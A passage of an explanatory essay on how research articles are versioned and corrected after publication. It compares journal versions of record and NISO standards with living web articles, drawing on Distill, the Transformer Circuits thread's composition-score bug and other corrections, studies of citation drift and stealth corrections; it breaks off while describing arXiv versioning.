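# Research articles corrected in public after publication, and fixed versions of record

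## What are a version of record and a living article?

If a research article published in an academic journal contains a wrong number, the editors traditionally leave the text alone and publish a separate notice that states the error and gives the right number. If the article is a page on its authors' own website, the authors can replace the number in the text itself, and later readers see the new one.

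AI research is published in both forms. Some of the best-known work on the inner workings of neural networks appeared as web articles that their authors kept correcting and annotating. These articles appeared first in the journal Distill (2016 to 2021) and, since 2021, on the Transformer Circuits thread, the website of the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic.

The *version of record* is the text that a publisher declares to be the definitive published form of an article. It is a *fixed version*, which means that the text stays the same after release and any later change needs a new version or a separate notice. A *correction notice*, often called an erratum or a corrigendum, is a public statement of what was wrong in an article and what the authors or editors have changed. The US National Library of Medicine (NLM), which runs the PubMed index of biomedical papers, recommends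 erratum notices in its *FAQ* on article versions as the way to alert readers and indexing services. A *retraction* is a declaration by the publisher or the authors that nobody should rely on the article any more, though the text usually stays online under a warning label.

A *living article* stays at one web address while its authors correct or extend it. They may keep a *version history*, a public record where readers can still open each version. They may also make a *silent edit*, a change they never mention to readers. A *preprint* is a manuscript that authors make public before a journal has accepted it, often on a server such as arXiv, which numbers each revision.

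A *DOI* (digital object identifier) is a permanent identifier that leads to a publication even if its web address changes. It does not guarantee that the text stays the same. *AI Can Find the Article. Can It Tell Which Version It Used?* (Hargitt and Smith, 2026) describes platforms that keep a single identifier while a work changes and others that give each version its own. In both cases, readers cannot tell from the identifier alone what changed or which text is newer.

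### The seven stages of a journal article

The nearest thing to an official vocabulary comes from the National Information Standards Organization (NISO), an American nonprofit that writes standards for publishers and libraries. In 2005 it joined with a publishers' association, ALPSP, because people searching online kept finding several versions of the same article with no sign of how they were related. The partners issued their answer in 2008 as a "recommended practice", which publishers are free to ignore. In it NISO (2008) distinguished seven stages:

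1. Author's Original: a text that its author thinks good enough to submit for review.
2. Submitted Manuscript Under Review: the text while a journal is reviewing it.
3. Accepted Manuscript: the text that the journal has accepted, with content and layout still as the author submitted them.
4. Proof: the copy-edited and typeset texts that the publisher makes on the way to publication.
5. Version of Record.
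6. Corrected Version of Record.
7. Enhanced Version of Record.

The last three matter most here, and the working group explained them in a draft of December 2006, NISO/ALPSP (2006). The draft defined a version of record as whatever a publisher makes available by "formally and exclusively declaring the article 'fit for publication'". By 2008 the definition opened with the words "a fixed version". PHAIDRA's *version of record*, a later definition that closely follows NISO's wording, adds that an early online release counts if the publisher formally identifies it as published and people can cite it by a permanent identifier. It does not count if copy-editing, proof corrections or typesetting are still to come.

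A text becomes the version of record when a publisher has finished working on it and declares it published. An article doesn't have to be correct to meet this definition. The publisher's site, a commercial database and a university repository may all hold copies, in several file formats, and the working group counted all these copies as one version.

A Corrected Version of Record fixes errors that were present at publication, whether they came from the author, the publisher or the processing. An Enhanced Version of Record is an article that was correct when published but that the publisher later updated because of new information or to add supplementary material. Fixing a mislabelled graph axis would produce a corrected version, while adding data from a follow-up experiment two years later would produce an enhanced one.

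The group had first proposed a single stage, the "Updated Version of Record", for both corrected and enhanced articles. Its reviewers objected strongly that users need to know which kind they are looking at, and the group dropped the proposal. The reviewers had a good case, because someone who built on the article has to check their own work after a correction but usually doesn't after an enhancement.

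The working group treated the version of record as a fixed stage, but it expected that an article might have several corrected or enhanced versions, which publishers could tell apart by date or version number. An article could therefore be corrected three times and remain in good standing. A version amended by anyone other than the publisher was not a formal corrected or enhanced version. The group also recommended that the data accompanying a changed article name whoever made the change, describe what they changed and link to the original version of record.

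The fixed record covers only the article's own text. If the article links to supplementary material, somebody can rewrite that material without creating a new version, as long as the link stays the same. For a paper that depends on linked code or data, the fixed record may leave out a good deal.

### Why keep a fixed record at all?

In the introduction to NISO's *Journal Article Versions (JAV)* (2008), the working group pointed to the tradition that journal articles are the "minutes of science", a fixed record of a body of work at a moment the scholar chooses. The group said such a record is useful for formalising academic achievement, distributing authoritative information, and building on what a field already knows.

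The comparison with minutes holds up fairly well. If a committee changes its mind in June, it records the change in June and leaves the minutes of its March meeting as they were. If the March minutes misreport what people decided, the committee corrects them openly at a later meeting, which is roughly how a journal handles an erratum. The comparison works less well for enhancements, because committees don't add what they learn later to the minutes of earlier meetings.

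In *Defining and certifying electronic publication* (*Learned Publishing*, 2000), a working group started from the fact that anyone can add to or change electronic content after release. The group accepted that articles now exist along a continuum of versions, looked for the most important fixed points on it, and picked out one version that citations and indexes should ideally point to. This argument is more modest than the one from minutes, because it allows any number of other versions to circulate as long as people who cite the article agree on which one they mean.

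The 2008 text contains some tension on this point. Its introduction opens by observing that researchers and publishers are quickly moving on from static, single copies of papers, and adds that authors may want to update their work and have readers use the latest version. The wider group of reviewers did not reach consensus on every issue.

### From one version of record to many

Twelve years later, in November 2020, NISO's members voted to revise the standard. In announcing the work, NISO wrote that preprints and publishers' experiments with updating had produced many versions of an article, all of them important and citable, which made a single version of record "less relevant". The practical problem was whether an article should have one DOI for all its versions or a new one for each, since publishers were doing both.

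The NISO group that took on the revision put the point more strongly, writing on its *JAV Revision Working Group* page that for many publishers the concept of a version of record "no longer applies or can ...". If the concept no longer applies, nobody vouches for any particular text, but if it applies to several instances, a publisher vouches for each in turn and readers need a way to tell them apart.

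NISO (2024) opened a draft to public comment from 23 May to 7 July of that year. STM, the publishers' international trade association, sent a detailed reply on the last day. STM (2024) supported the draft's main innovation, *semantic versioning*, a numbering system borrowed from software in which a step from 1.0 to 1.1 signals a minor change and a step to 2.0 a major one. STM also agreed that editors should decide for themselves which changes are major. But it called the phrase "no longer applies" too strong and potentially misleading. STM conceded that the version of record was no longer a single static object on a library shelf, but said the concept was still essential to trustworthy communication.

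STM's members earn part of their income by vouching for versions of record, so their position is unsurprising, but they were right about the draft. A few pages after the sweeping phrase, the working group had kept nearly the old definition, beginning "a fixed article". It is hard to see why the group would define the term so carefully if it no longer applied.

STM also questioned smaller details of the working group's proposals. The group wanted citations to include the article's stage and version number, but STM feared this would make reference lists illegible. The group wanted a retraction to count as a major version change, and STM asked why it should not have its own stage or marker. Readers used to software version numbers would take a retracted paper numbered 2.0 for an improved one. The group also suggested that each citable version might receive a new DOI, as long as the new text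 had not overwritten the old. STM wondered how a new version would overwrite an older one in practice.

On an ordinary website, saving a file overwrites the previous version. The publishers were thinking of systems that keep each release as a separate object, which a living article does only if somebody builds a version history for it. STM also wanted the word "article" to cover only works meant for formal publication by a body independent of the author, with some form of peer review. On that reading, the standard doesn't cover a paper that a company's researchers put on the company's own site, however carefully they maintain it.

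The group was still finishing its replies to the comments in the spring of 2026, according to NISO's *Working Group Connection, April 2026* (2026). NISO published the new standard as RP-8-2026 on 5 October 2026, nearly six years after the vote. In its announcement, NISO (2026) says that preprints, new publishing models and updates after publication have made it common for one article to exist in many public versions. The announcement does not include the line about the version of record no longer applying. The goals that NISO (2026) lists in its abstract for the standard include recommending how publishers should assign identifiers to each version, and letting indexes combine an article's citations while people can still cite each version separately.

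Taylor & Francis checks its article files against a set of rules called *article-version*, which covers both the 2008 standard and the 2026 revision. For files that follow the 2008 standard, the publisher accepts "Corrected Version of Record" as a label. For files that follow the revision, it accepts six stages, which no longer include the corrected and enhanced ones, and the version of record is the only stage after the proof. A separate field holds a semantic version number. Hargitt, who co-chaired the revision, and Smith explain that any stage, including the version of record, may be updated more than once, so the stage alone cannot identify a text. In the scheme they describe, the number shows whether a change is limited, meaningful or substantial, and a minimal citation is the DOI plus the version.

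If other publishers implement the standard as Taylor & Francis has, an article will remain the "version of record" each time its text changes. That is a real concession to the living article. But it also seems to leave out something the reviewers of 2006 had insisted readers should know, because a version number shows how large a change was and not whether the original was wrong. A publisher can still supply that information in a correction notice. Hargitt and Smith also note that the standard provides no channel for telling the holders of older copies that a text has changed.

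### Three questions that people run together

Debates over whether research articles should be fixed or living usually involve several questions at once: whether the text may change after publication, whether anyone tells readers that it has changed, and whether readers can still open the old text.

Whether the text changes, whether readers are told, and whether the old wording stays available are separate questions. A journal that prints a separate erratum announces the error and leaves the original text in place, although a reader who opens only the article may never see the notice. Under the 2006 recommendations for a Corrected Version of Record, the publisher changes the text, describes the change and links to the earlier version. If a publisher instead replaces the file and adds a note saying so, readers know about the change but can no longer see the old text. A silent edit also removes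 the old text, but without telling readers.

Calling an article "living" means only that its text may change. The authors must still decide whether to keep past versions and whether to tell readers about changes, and it is easy to do only one of these. If they keep every past version in a public archive but never mention it on the article's page, a careful investigator can reconstruct what happened, but ordinary readers will not notice. A dated note that the third paragraph has been corrected tells every reader about the change, but if the earlier text was not kept, someone who quoted that paragraph a month before can no longer show that the quotation was accurate.

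## How do Distill and the Transformer Circuits thread correct their articles?

Distill stored its articles in a version control system, as programmers do with software, so an article could change after publication without the earlier text being lost. Anthropic's interpretability team, which included one of the people who had run Distill, adopted part of this arrangement for the Transformer Circuits thread and seems to have dropped the rest.

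### Distill's procedure

Distill's editors wrote in *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid* that they preferred web pages to PDFs because web pages can hold interactive diagrams. Web pages are also easy to edit, so the journal needed a way to track edits.

It used GitHub, a site where programmers keep files in *repositories*. A repository is a folder that stores each saved version of its files and the date of every change. Anyone with access can file a *GitHub issue*, a numbered report of an error or a suggestion, or send a *pull request*, a ready-made edit that the owner can accept or decline. In its instructions to authors, Distill set out a procedure that ran roughly as follows:

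1. The authors put the source files of their article in a repository, which they could keep private during review.
2. Editors and reviewers wrote their comments as issues in that repository.
3. On publication, Distill made the repository public and moved it to its own GitHub account for preservation. The reviews became public at the same time.
4. Readers who found a mistake filed a new issue or sent a pull request. A footer headed "Updates and Corrections" invited them to.
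5. When the authors changed the source files, the repository kept both the old wording and the new.
6. If the authors left a significant issue unaddressed, Distill could display it in the margin of the article.

The last step is unusual. At an ordinary journal, a reader who finds an error has to persuade the editors to publish a notice, and the authors can delay. At Distill, a critic whom the authors ignored might still reach everyone who opened the article, if the moderators decided the issue deserved it.

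In an editorial on its first year, Distill (2018) gave Gabriel Goh's article on momentum, a technique for training neural networks, as an example of an article with a public history. Readers could see how Goh had changed the article since publication, step back through the early drafts, and read the exchange with the reviewers. Readers had also sent pull requests that fixed typos, edited the text more thoroughly, and started discussions with the author. These examples mostly concern wording, so they show that the system worked for small repairs but are weaker evidence of how it would have handled a wrong result.

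The footers of the 2018 and 2021 editorials contain a one-sentence request that readers create an issue, but no link to a list of changes. Readers had to open the repository to find out whether the text had changed.

Some disagreements are too large to handle in an issue. In 2019 Distill published a discussion article about a much-debated paper on *adversarial examples*, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. The paper had appeared elsewhere, so Distill had no text to correct. Other researchers wrote comments, and the paper's authors responded. Looking back on its discussion articles, Distill (2021) reported that reviewers put in "orders of magnitude more energy" when they felt that a review mattered to the community and would count as a scientific contribution.

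### Why Distill stopped

Distill's editors announced a one-year break on 2 July 2021, and it became indefinite. Most of their reasons concerned the work of running a journal. The editors were volunteers. They had spent more than 50 hours on some early articles, helping authors with diagrams and prose, and then had to accept or reject the same authors' work. When editors published their own articles in Distill, critics saw the journal as a means of self-promotion. Several volunteers burned out.

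Distill's editors had hoped that publishing interactive articles in a journal would make institutions take them seriously. By 2021 they had lost faith in this idea, because they believed that institutions open to new formats would take such articles seriously wherever they appeared, and that conservative institutions would not, even if a journal published them. They now thought that few people wrote interactive articles because the work takes a lot of effort and a rare mix of scientific and design skills.

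Distill's editors explained at length in the editorial what had worn them out, and they did not blame public correction. This is only weak evidence that public correction takes little work, because Distill was tiny (it had published 12 papers by August 2018) and handling issues may have been a small part of a very large workload. Still, the editors had little reason to leave public correction out if it had worn them out too.

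Distill's editors concluded in an editorial that most papers would do better on their authors' own websites. Chris Olah, who helped draft the editorial, was soon publishing that way at Anthropic.

### What the thread kept

The main example here is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, which Anthropic's team published on 22 December 2021. It describes a method for working out what small language models compute. Olah led the project and drafted the text.

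The paper has a "Comments & Replications" section near the end, which the authors credit to Distill's experiment with discussion articles. The section is for comments by other researchers, attempts to repeat the results, and later updates by the authors. One entry summarises follow-up research as of February 2023.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), the team acknowledged that readers might miss comments added at the bottom of an article long after publication, and it printed a digest of recent ones. The digest reaches only people who follow the thread, but Hargitt and Smith found in the new NISO standard no similar way to notify earlier readers.

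The Transformer Circuits thread seems to have dropped the GitHub part of Distill's procedure. The Framework paper appears to have no "Updates and Corrections" footer, no invitation to file issues and no dated list of changes, though it gives an email address for correspondence. The acknowledgments credit Ken Kahn with finding several typos and Matthew Rahtz with reporting broken links, but readers can't tell which words changed or when. That hardly matters for typos, but it matters more for a mistake in the results, which the paper also had.

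### The bug in the matrix library

The paper is about very small *transformers*, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Its *attention heads* move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Elhage and colleagues removed most of the other components and studied models with at most two layers of attention heads.

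In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. The authors call this *composition*, and their best-known finding, the *induction head*, depends on it. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. If a text has mentioned Ada Lovelace and then reaches "Ada" again, an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely. It can do this because a *previous-token head* in the first layer has already marked each token with the identity of the one before it.

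To find out which heads compose, the paper multiplied the matrices of a first-layer head by those of a second-layer head and measured the size of the product. The first head reads with the matrix V and writes with the matrix O. The second head uses the matrix Q to form its *query*, which is what it is looking for, and the matrix K to form its *keys*, which are what each token offers to be matched against. For composition through the keys, the product is QᵀKOV, where ᵀ means that rows and columns are swapped. The paper took the *Frobenius norm* of this product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), divided it by the norms of QᵀK and OV, and subtracted the score that random matrices of the same shape would get.

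In the paper's typical model, QᵀKOV has 768 rows and 768 columns. Moving Qᵀ from the front of the product to the back gives a matrix with 64 rows and 64 columns, which is much faster to work with. This is valid for computing the trace (the sum of the entries on the main diagonal) or the nonzero eigenvalues, because these are the same for AB and BA. The team's library for fast matrix calculations also used this method for the Frobenius norm, for which it is not valid.

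A small example shows the failure. Let A have the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), and let B have the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0).

| Product | First row | Second row | Trace | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BA | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The traces are equal, but the norms differ. A and B each have a norm of 1, so dividing by their norms changes nothing, and 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest possible scores before subtracting the random baseline. In the worst case, the shortcut can therefore give the maximum score when there is no composition, or the minimum score when composition is at its maximum.

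A valid shortcut uses the fact that the squared Frobenius norm of QᵀKOV equals the trace of (QQᵀ)(KO)(VVᵀ)(KO)ᵀ, in which every bracket is a 64-by-64 matrix. The reordering works because it happens inside a trace. In their correction note, Elhage and colleagues guess that whoever wrote the code may have treated the singular values, which determine the Frobenius norm, as if they were eigenvalues.

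The code had computed the norm of KOVQᵀ or of VQᵀKO. Both put V right next to Qᵀ, while the intended product keeps them at opposite ends. According to the note, the result measured how much the second head's query draws on the same subspace (roughly, the same kind of information) that the first head had moved. Induction heads need this match. For example, the query is for "Ada", and the previous-token head has marked "Lovelace" as the token that followed "Ada". The faulty score was therefore high for induction heads paired with a previous-token head, and it filtered out other kinds of composition, so a real phenomenon looked tidier than it was.

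The corrected diagram shows the link to the previous-token head as being as important as before, but with more composition around it. The main addition is that two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens instead of only the previous one.

### What the correction left standing

The authors left the faulty diagram in place and added a box above it, headed "Correction", to warn readers that a bug affected the figure and direct them to a detailed comment further down. In that comment, under Olah's name, they explain the mistake, give the formulas, and show the original and corrected plots together.

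The warning is hard to miss, and anyone who cited the old diagram can still find it. The explanation is also better than a GitHub record alone, which shows which lines changed but not why the change matters. Although the article could be edited, the correction works much like a journal erratum, except that the notice sits directly above the error.

But the surrounding prose still describes the old diagram. Just below it, the text says that significant composition in this model occurs through the keys and "only with one layer 0 head" (layer 0 is the first layer), which the correction note contradicts. Elhage and colleagues write in the note that the bug affects the interpretation of the section "in some ways", and readers have to work out for themselves which other sentences are still correct.

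Most of them seem to be. The strongest evidence for induction heads comes from a test that doesn't use the norm. The model received random tokens, repeated three times, and the heads attended to the right places.

The paper also ignores *V-composition*, in which a second-layer head passes on information that a first-layer head has already moved. The authors based this decision on scores from the same diagram, which have the same error. However, they had also checked it by running the model repeatedly with its attention patterns frozen, cutting out the paths that pass through two heads, and measuring how much worse its predictions became. The effect was small, which supports the decision, and the bug didn't affect this test.

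"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" picked out the induction heads by their high composition scores, then showed that the matrices involved had mostly positive eigenvalues, as its theory of induction predicts. It anticipated the objection that this was circular, and replied that a large composition score gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues. The score turned out to have favoured induction heads, which makes the objection look stronger. The reply probably still holds, because a matrix and its negative have the same norm, whichever order the code multiplies in. The correction note doesn't discuss the point.

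### When readers found out

Neither the correction note nor the box above the diagram appears to be dated, so readers have to work out the order of events from other sources.

Olah had acknowledged the bug earlier on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, well into a long reply about whether induction heads do anything besides induction. Olah wrote that the team had misunderstood the induction heads in its two-layer model because of a bug in a library Olah had written, and that this was on a list of planned corrections to past papers. The comment probably dates from between January and mid-March 2023, because the discussion began that year and another post had linked to a newer comment of Olah's there by 16 March.

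The diagram had no warning for at least a year, and for some time people who followed the forum knew about the error while people who read only the paper did not. The correction may have been up by 24 May 2023, when Anthropic's digest listed the Framework paper among those with new comments, but those comments could have been the summary of follow-up research. If the paper had a public repository like the ones Distill used, anyone could look up the date of the correction.

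In the forum comment, Olah also gave an explanation that is missing from the correction note. The team had chosen this model because it seemed to be the simplest case of composition they could find. If the faulty scores made the model look simple, the bug influenced the choice of example as well as one picture of it. Olah added that the mistake did not reflect the team's general understanding of induction heads. The paper supports this, since it states elsewhere that induction heads in other models can match on more than one earlier token.

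A second item on Olah's list concerned *skip-trigrams*, patterns in which one earlier token and the current token together change the odds of the next. Elhage and colleagues had described one-layer models largely in these terms. Buck Shlegeris constructed a task that a one-layer model can solve and a set of skip-trigrams cannot. The model can solve it because a head that attends more to one token must attend less to another, which lets earlier tokens interact. Olah replied that skip-trigrams compete for attention and that readers might have taken the paper to claim more than intended, but he agreed to add a clarification with a link to the example. Anthropic described the example in its May 2023 update, but the comments on the Framework paper do not seem to include it, so someone who reads only the paper will see the corrected diagram without learning of the objection.

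Olah returned to the paper two years later in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2025). By then researchers had methods for extracting *features*, the individual properties that a model represents internally, and Olah used them to restate ideas that the 2021 paper had expressed through eigenvalues. For instance, a copying head turns the feature for seeing a word into the feature for saying it. Olah presented this as a new article and did not mention the bug, but the new description of an induction head includes matching on the token before the current one, which fits the corrected diagram better than the original one.

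## What do readers lose when a cited article can change?

The three main arguments for fixed versions are that a citation has to identify one text, that critics have to be able to show what the authors claimed, and that authors shouldn't be able to erase an error or a failed prediction. Each has a serious counterargument, usually that a fixed text has drawbacks too.

### A citation has to pick out one text

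When researchers write that they followed the method in an article, this helps readers only if they can find the method the researchers saw. On the Transformer Circuits thread, a missing square root sign kept readers from doing so.

In its January 2025 update, Anthropic described how it trains *sparse autoencoders*, networks that break a model's internal activity down into features. Training starts with random weights drawn from a range given in the update. According to an undated note near the top, an earlier version of the page wrongly gave this range as ±1/n instead of ±1/√n, where n is the number of values in the input.

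The weights belong to the decoder, the half of the network that turns features back into model activity. When the network reconstructs its own input, the decoder has n weights for each feature. For n = 4,096, √n is 64, so the right formula draws weights from between −0.0156 and 0.0156, while the wrong one draws them from a range 64 times narrower, between −0.00024 and 0.00024. The length of each feature's weight vector (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) is typically about 0.58 under the right formula, however large n is. Under the wrong formula it shrinks as n grows, and is about 0.009 at n = 4,096.

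The mistake may not have done much damage. With the settings that Anthropic recommends, each training step can change a weight by roughly 0.0002, so the weights could reach the intended size within about a hundred steps. But the penalties that keep features sparse and prevent some from becoming permanently inactive also depend on the length of those lists, so they would have been much weaker at the start. The note doesn't discuss either point.

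A team that copied the range can't tell from an undated note which version it used, but it can check its own code. If the team's paper only cites Anthropic's January 2025 update for the starting weights, readers can't tell which of two formulas the experiment used.

Anthropic asks readers to treat the update like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, which somewhat lowers the standard it has to meet. But Anthropic also hopes outside groups will find the setup a useful starting point, and those groups need the formulas to be right.

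That need is also the best reply to the argument. If the page could not have been changed, it would have kept giving the wrong range to new readers who missed the separate notice. *Beyond journals and peer review* (2013) makes this complaint about journals and repeats Nosek and Bar-Anan's example of a published article with critical errors in its analysis. The editor of another journal had cited that article as a model of how to do the analysis.

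Anthropic's note also quotes the wrong formula, so readers can still see the old wording of the one line it mentions. Readers lost the date of the change, which would have taken a few characters to add. The page seems to contain another error, so they may need a date for a future correction too. It gives the decoder's dimensions as n by o, where o is the size of the output, but the decoder has to accept m feature values, so one dimension should be m.

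### How often do cited pages change?

The largest measurement here comes from *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016), which studied *content drift*, a change in what a web address shows after someone cites it. The study began with 1,059,742 links in science, technology and medicine articles published between 1997 and 2012. The links led to project websites, blogs, videos and other pages that were not scholarly papers.

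It is hard to know what a web page looked like when an author cited it. Jones and colleagues searched 19 web archives for the last snapshot of each page before the citing article came out and the first one after. If the two matched on four measures of text similarity, they assumed the author had seen the same text. That left 313,591 links, about 30% of the total. In August 2015 they compared those snapshots with the live pages. About a fifth of the pages were gone, and a few thousand others couldn't be compared. Of the 241,091 that remained, 76% had changed.

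The study used a very strict standard, counting a page as changed if even one word was different. The most frequently cited address was the homepage of the programming language R, which readers would expect to change. On a looser test, which required an average similarity score above 80 out of 100, about 60 to 70% of the pages cited in 2012 had stayed stable. But this test can miss large changes in meaning. In the study's own example, "birds eat cats" and "cats eat birds" score 91.8. A page would almost certainly pass as unchanged if 1/n were replaced with 1/√n.

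The sample may also understate drift because it leaves out every page whose text changed around the time of publication. Almost a third of all the links had snapshots from before and after publication that did not match.

Jones and colleagues point out that a cited page whose content has changed can do more harm than one that no longer loads. A reader who gets an error message knows that the source is missing, but a reader who gets a changed page may mistake it for the text that the author cited.

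Other studies have found less drift. Jones and colleagues review work by Zittrain and colleagues, who checked the links in US Supreme Court opinions by hand and found that around half no longer led to the intended material. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure* (2026) cites a 2017 study by Massicotte and Botter that found drift of about 50% in the references of doctoral theses.

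Automated checks can overstate how often cited pages change. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, examined 6,156 pairs of a claim and the web source cited for it, taken from a set of expert-checked AI answers. Web servers send the code 200 to signal success, but they often send it with a page that contains only a bot check, an error message or an empty frame. When Zhang counted these pages as real content, 21.9% of the pairs seemed to have drifted silently. Without them, the figure fell to 5.8%. Jones and colleagues also used a simple download tool, so some of the pages they counted as changed may have been missing.

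These percentages can't be applied to living articles. Jones and colleagues deliberately excluded scholarly papers, and most of the pages they studied belonged to people who didn't think of themselves as keeping a scholarly record. People who write living articles know that others cite them. Still, the studies show that a web address and a year are weak evidence of what a citing author read, and Anthropic's suggested citations give little more than that.

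*Exploring researcher preference for the version of record* describes a survey by the publisher Springer Nature and the networking site ResearchGate in which 83% of respondents preferred to cite the version of record, 9% the accepted manuscript and 2% a preprint. Research Professional News, in *Springer Nature finds that researchers are more comfortable using the article "version of record"*, reported that the survey covered 1,335 researchers and that Springer Nature used the result to argue for funding the kind of open access it sells.

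Like the commercial interest, the reasons respondents gave for their preference weaken this survey as evidence for fixed texts. They cited peer review, readability and the reassurance of formal publication, but an article could have all of these and still change later. The survey compared stages of a journal article, so it is better evidence that researchers want somebody to have checked what they cite.

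### Critics need to show what the authors claimed

Criticism often depends on exact wording. To judge the dispute over skip-trigrams, for example, readers needed the Framework paper's original passage. If authors can soften a sentence after a critic attacks it, later readers may think the critic invented the claim.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic in July 2026, shows what can happen when an article changes while people are criticizing it. The paper borrows from *global workspace theory* in neuroscience, which holds that the brain does most of its work in separate, unconscious processes, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many of those processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. For each token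 in a model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later. They call the set of these patterns the *J-space*, and they found that the model also uses them for reasoning it doesn't write down.

Anthropic published the paper with an *External commentary* (2026) by three groups of invited experts. Two of the experts, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, had helped develop the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they say they discussed the work with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic in May and June 2026, while the report was "still evolving, partly in response to our queries". They kept their original objections and added italicized passages about findings that came after their first draft.

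One objection concerned *ignition*, in which information is supposed to enter the brain's workspace suddenly and completely or not at all. Dehaene and Naccache wrote that the paper had not established this for the J-space, and suggested showing a model stimuli of graded strength and looking for a sharp threshold. The published paper has a test much like this. Gurnee and colleagues blended the representations of two country names in varying proportions and put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the model's early layers, the activity followed the proportions smoothly, but from about layer 38 it jumped to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache report this result in italics directly below their objection.

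They treat several other points in the same way:

- They thought that the J-space, with about 25 active concepts, held far more than human working memory. Later analyses suggested that many of these overlap and that the number of coherent ideas is nearer six.
- They proposed testing whether the J-space is needed to connect two items across a gap. Lindsey designed a version with word sequences, in which the first word determines the last. Preliminary results showed that suppressing the J-space hurt the model's predictions across longer gaps but not between neighbouring words.
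- They suggested asking the model to act against an automatic response. Gurnee and colleagues gave it a passage that implied France and told it to name a different country. When they removed the representation of France from the early workspace layers, the model failed to avoid the word about five times as often, though it could still name France when asked.

The gain is considerable, because if Anthropic had frozen the text in May, the objections would have gone unanswered until a later paper, or for good. The italics also show that critics had described some of these tests before they saw the results, which the paper itself doesn't make clear. That makes the results more convincing, because the team couldn't have chosen only the tests it already knew its model would pass.

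Readers can see both the original commentary and its later additions in italics, but they see only the published version of the paper. In the commentary's plain passages, "the paper" means a draft, so someone who checks the complaint about a missing ignition experiment will find that experiment in the published text. The italics also don't always show whether the commentary prompted a change. Dehaene and Naccache state that the tests of gaps and avoidance followed from their suggestions, but they describe the ignition result only as an analysis added later. Gurnee and colleagues thank 23 outside readers, including both neuroscientists, for feedback on "earlier versions", without listing what changed. The commentary also cites figure 24 for an experiment on the model's stream of consciousness, which is figure 25 in the published paper. That could be a typing error or the draft's numbering.

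All of this happened before publication. Ordinary peer review hides just as much, since the public never sees the drafts that reviewers at most journals object to, and the objections usually disappear with the drafts. Dehaene and Naccache left a better record than that. A paper that kept changing after its critics had published would be a harder case.

Another of the invited commentaries shows how critics can protect themselves by quoting the paper. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, from two research nonprofits, separate three claims of increasing strength: that some representations in the model are privileged, that these form a unified stream, and that the stream is a workspace of the kind the theory describes. They find strong support for the first claim and are not fully convinced of the second. Their argument depends on which of these the paper asserts, so they quote its central sentence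 and give the section number. The quotation matches the published text. If Anthropic later rewrote the sentence, the commentary would still contain the old wording, but readers would have only the critics' word that it had appeared in the paper.

### Authors should not be able to erase their mistakes

A prediction is valuable because researchers made it before they knew the answer. For instance, Gurnee and colleagues predict that language models able to generate images could develop a visual part of their workspace. If researchers look for one and don't find it, the prediction should remain in the article so that readers can judge how far to trust the theory behind it. Errors should also stay on record. Elhage and colleagues chose to keep their faulty diagram online, but a less scrupulous team could have replaced it.

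*Visible, Trackable, Forkable* (2026) argues that a system meant to stop researchers from erasing mistakes leads them to hide mistakes instead. A software bug is routine because programmers expect to issue a patch, but an error in a finished paper can severely damage a career. *Scientific Utopia* (2012) describes retractions, errata and published comments as extremely rare, and it cites a check of published statistics in which 15% of articles had an incorrect statistical conclusion.

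Errors are common and corrections are rare. This could be because researchers hide their mistakes, don't notice them, or don't think a notice is worth the trouble. Making corrections easier should help in all three cases, but it would also let dishonest authors change a page in a minute, just as honest ones could.

Publishers of fixed versions make silent edits too. *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius and colleagues, 2024) collected cases of publishers changing articles without any notice. An update, *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2026), added 32 articles, bringing the total from 131 to 163.

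Only eight of the 32 cases are listed as changes to the content. In three of these, Elsevier replaced an image without a notice, although it had told the researchers that it does not correct articles that way. It retracted all three articles, but not until 4 to 12 months after somebody spotted the change. Nineteen of the new cases came from the publisher MDPI. In 16 of them, MDPI had moved articles out of special issues whose editor was also an author. A major index of open-access journals can remove a journal if more than 25% of a special issue comes from the issue's editor, and moving the articles lowered that share. MDPI disputes that this counts as a stealth correction, and Aquarius and colleagues have found no recent cases at MDPI.

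*Academ-AI* (2024) documents smaller edits. Several journal articles contained the words "Regenerate response", the label of a chatbot's button, which the authors had apparently pasted in with the chatbot's text. The words later disappeared without a formal correction. In one article, a statement that the authors had used AI only for proofreading replaced them, and then that statement disappeared too.

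Nobody knows how common such edits are. Aquarius and colleagues rely on chance finds and assume that they have seen a small minority, so their count is no basis for comparing how often journals and writers of living articles make such edits. But the edits they found do show that a "fixed" version depends on the publisher keeping its promise not to change it.

Even an honest correction can leave readers unsure which file they have. Less than two months after *Scholarly Context Adrift* was published, a separate notice with its own DOI, *Correction* (2017), corrected two authors' affiliation. A copy that the University of Edinburgh labels as the version of record already has the right affiliation. The error may have been only in another format, or somebody may have replaced the file.

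Most stealth corrections come to light because someone notices that two copies of an article differ. They are easier to catch in journal articles, because readers download PDFs and keep them for years, while few people save copies of web pages. Journal files are also usually controlled by a publisher rather than the authors, though the MDPI cases suggest that publishers have reputations to protect too. Anthropic both employs the Transformer Circuits authors and runs the website, so an outsider who suspects a silent edit there needs a copy that Anthropic doesn't control.

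## Can an article be both fixed and open to correction?

Authors can correct their papers on the preprint server arXiv, but they can't remove earlier versions, so readers can always check the old wording.

### Numbered versions on arXiv

arXiv explains in *Submission Version Availability* that it treats each version, once public, as a permanent part of the scientific record. A correction goes like this:

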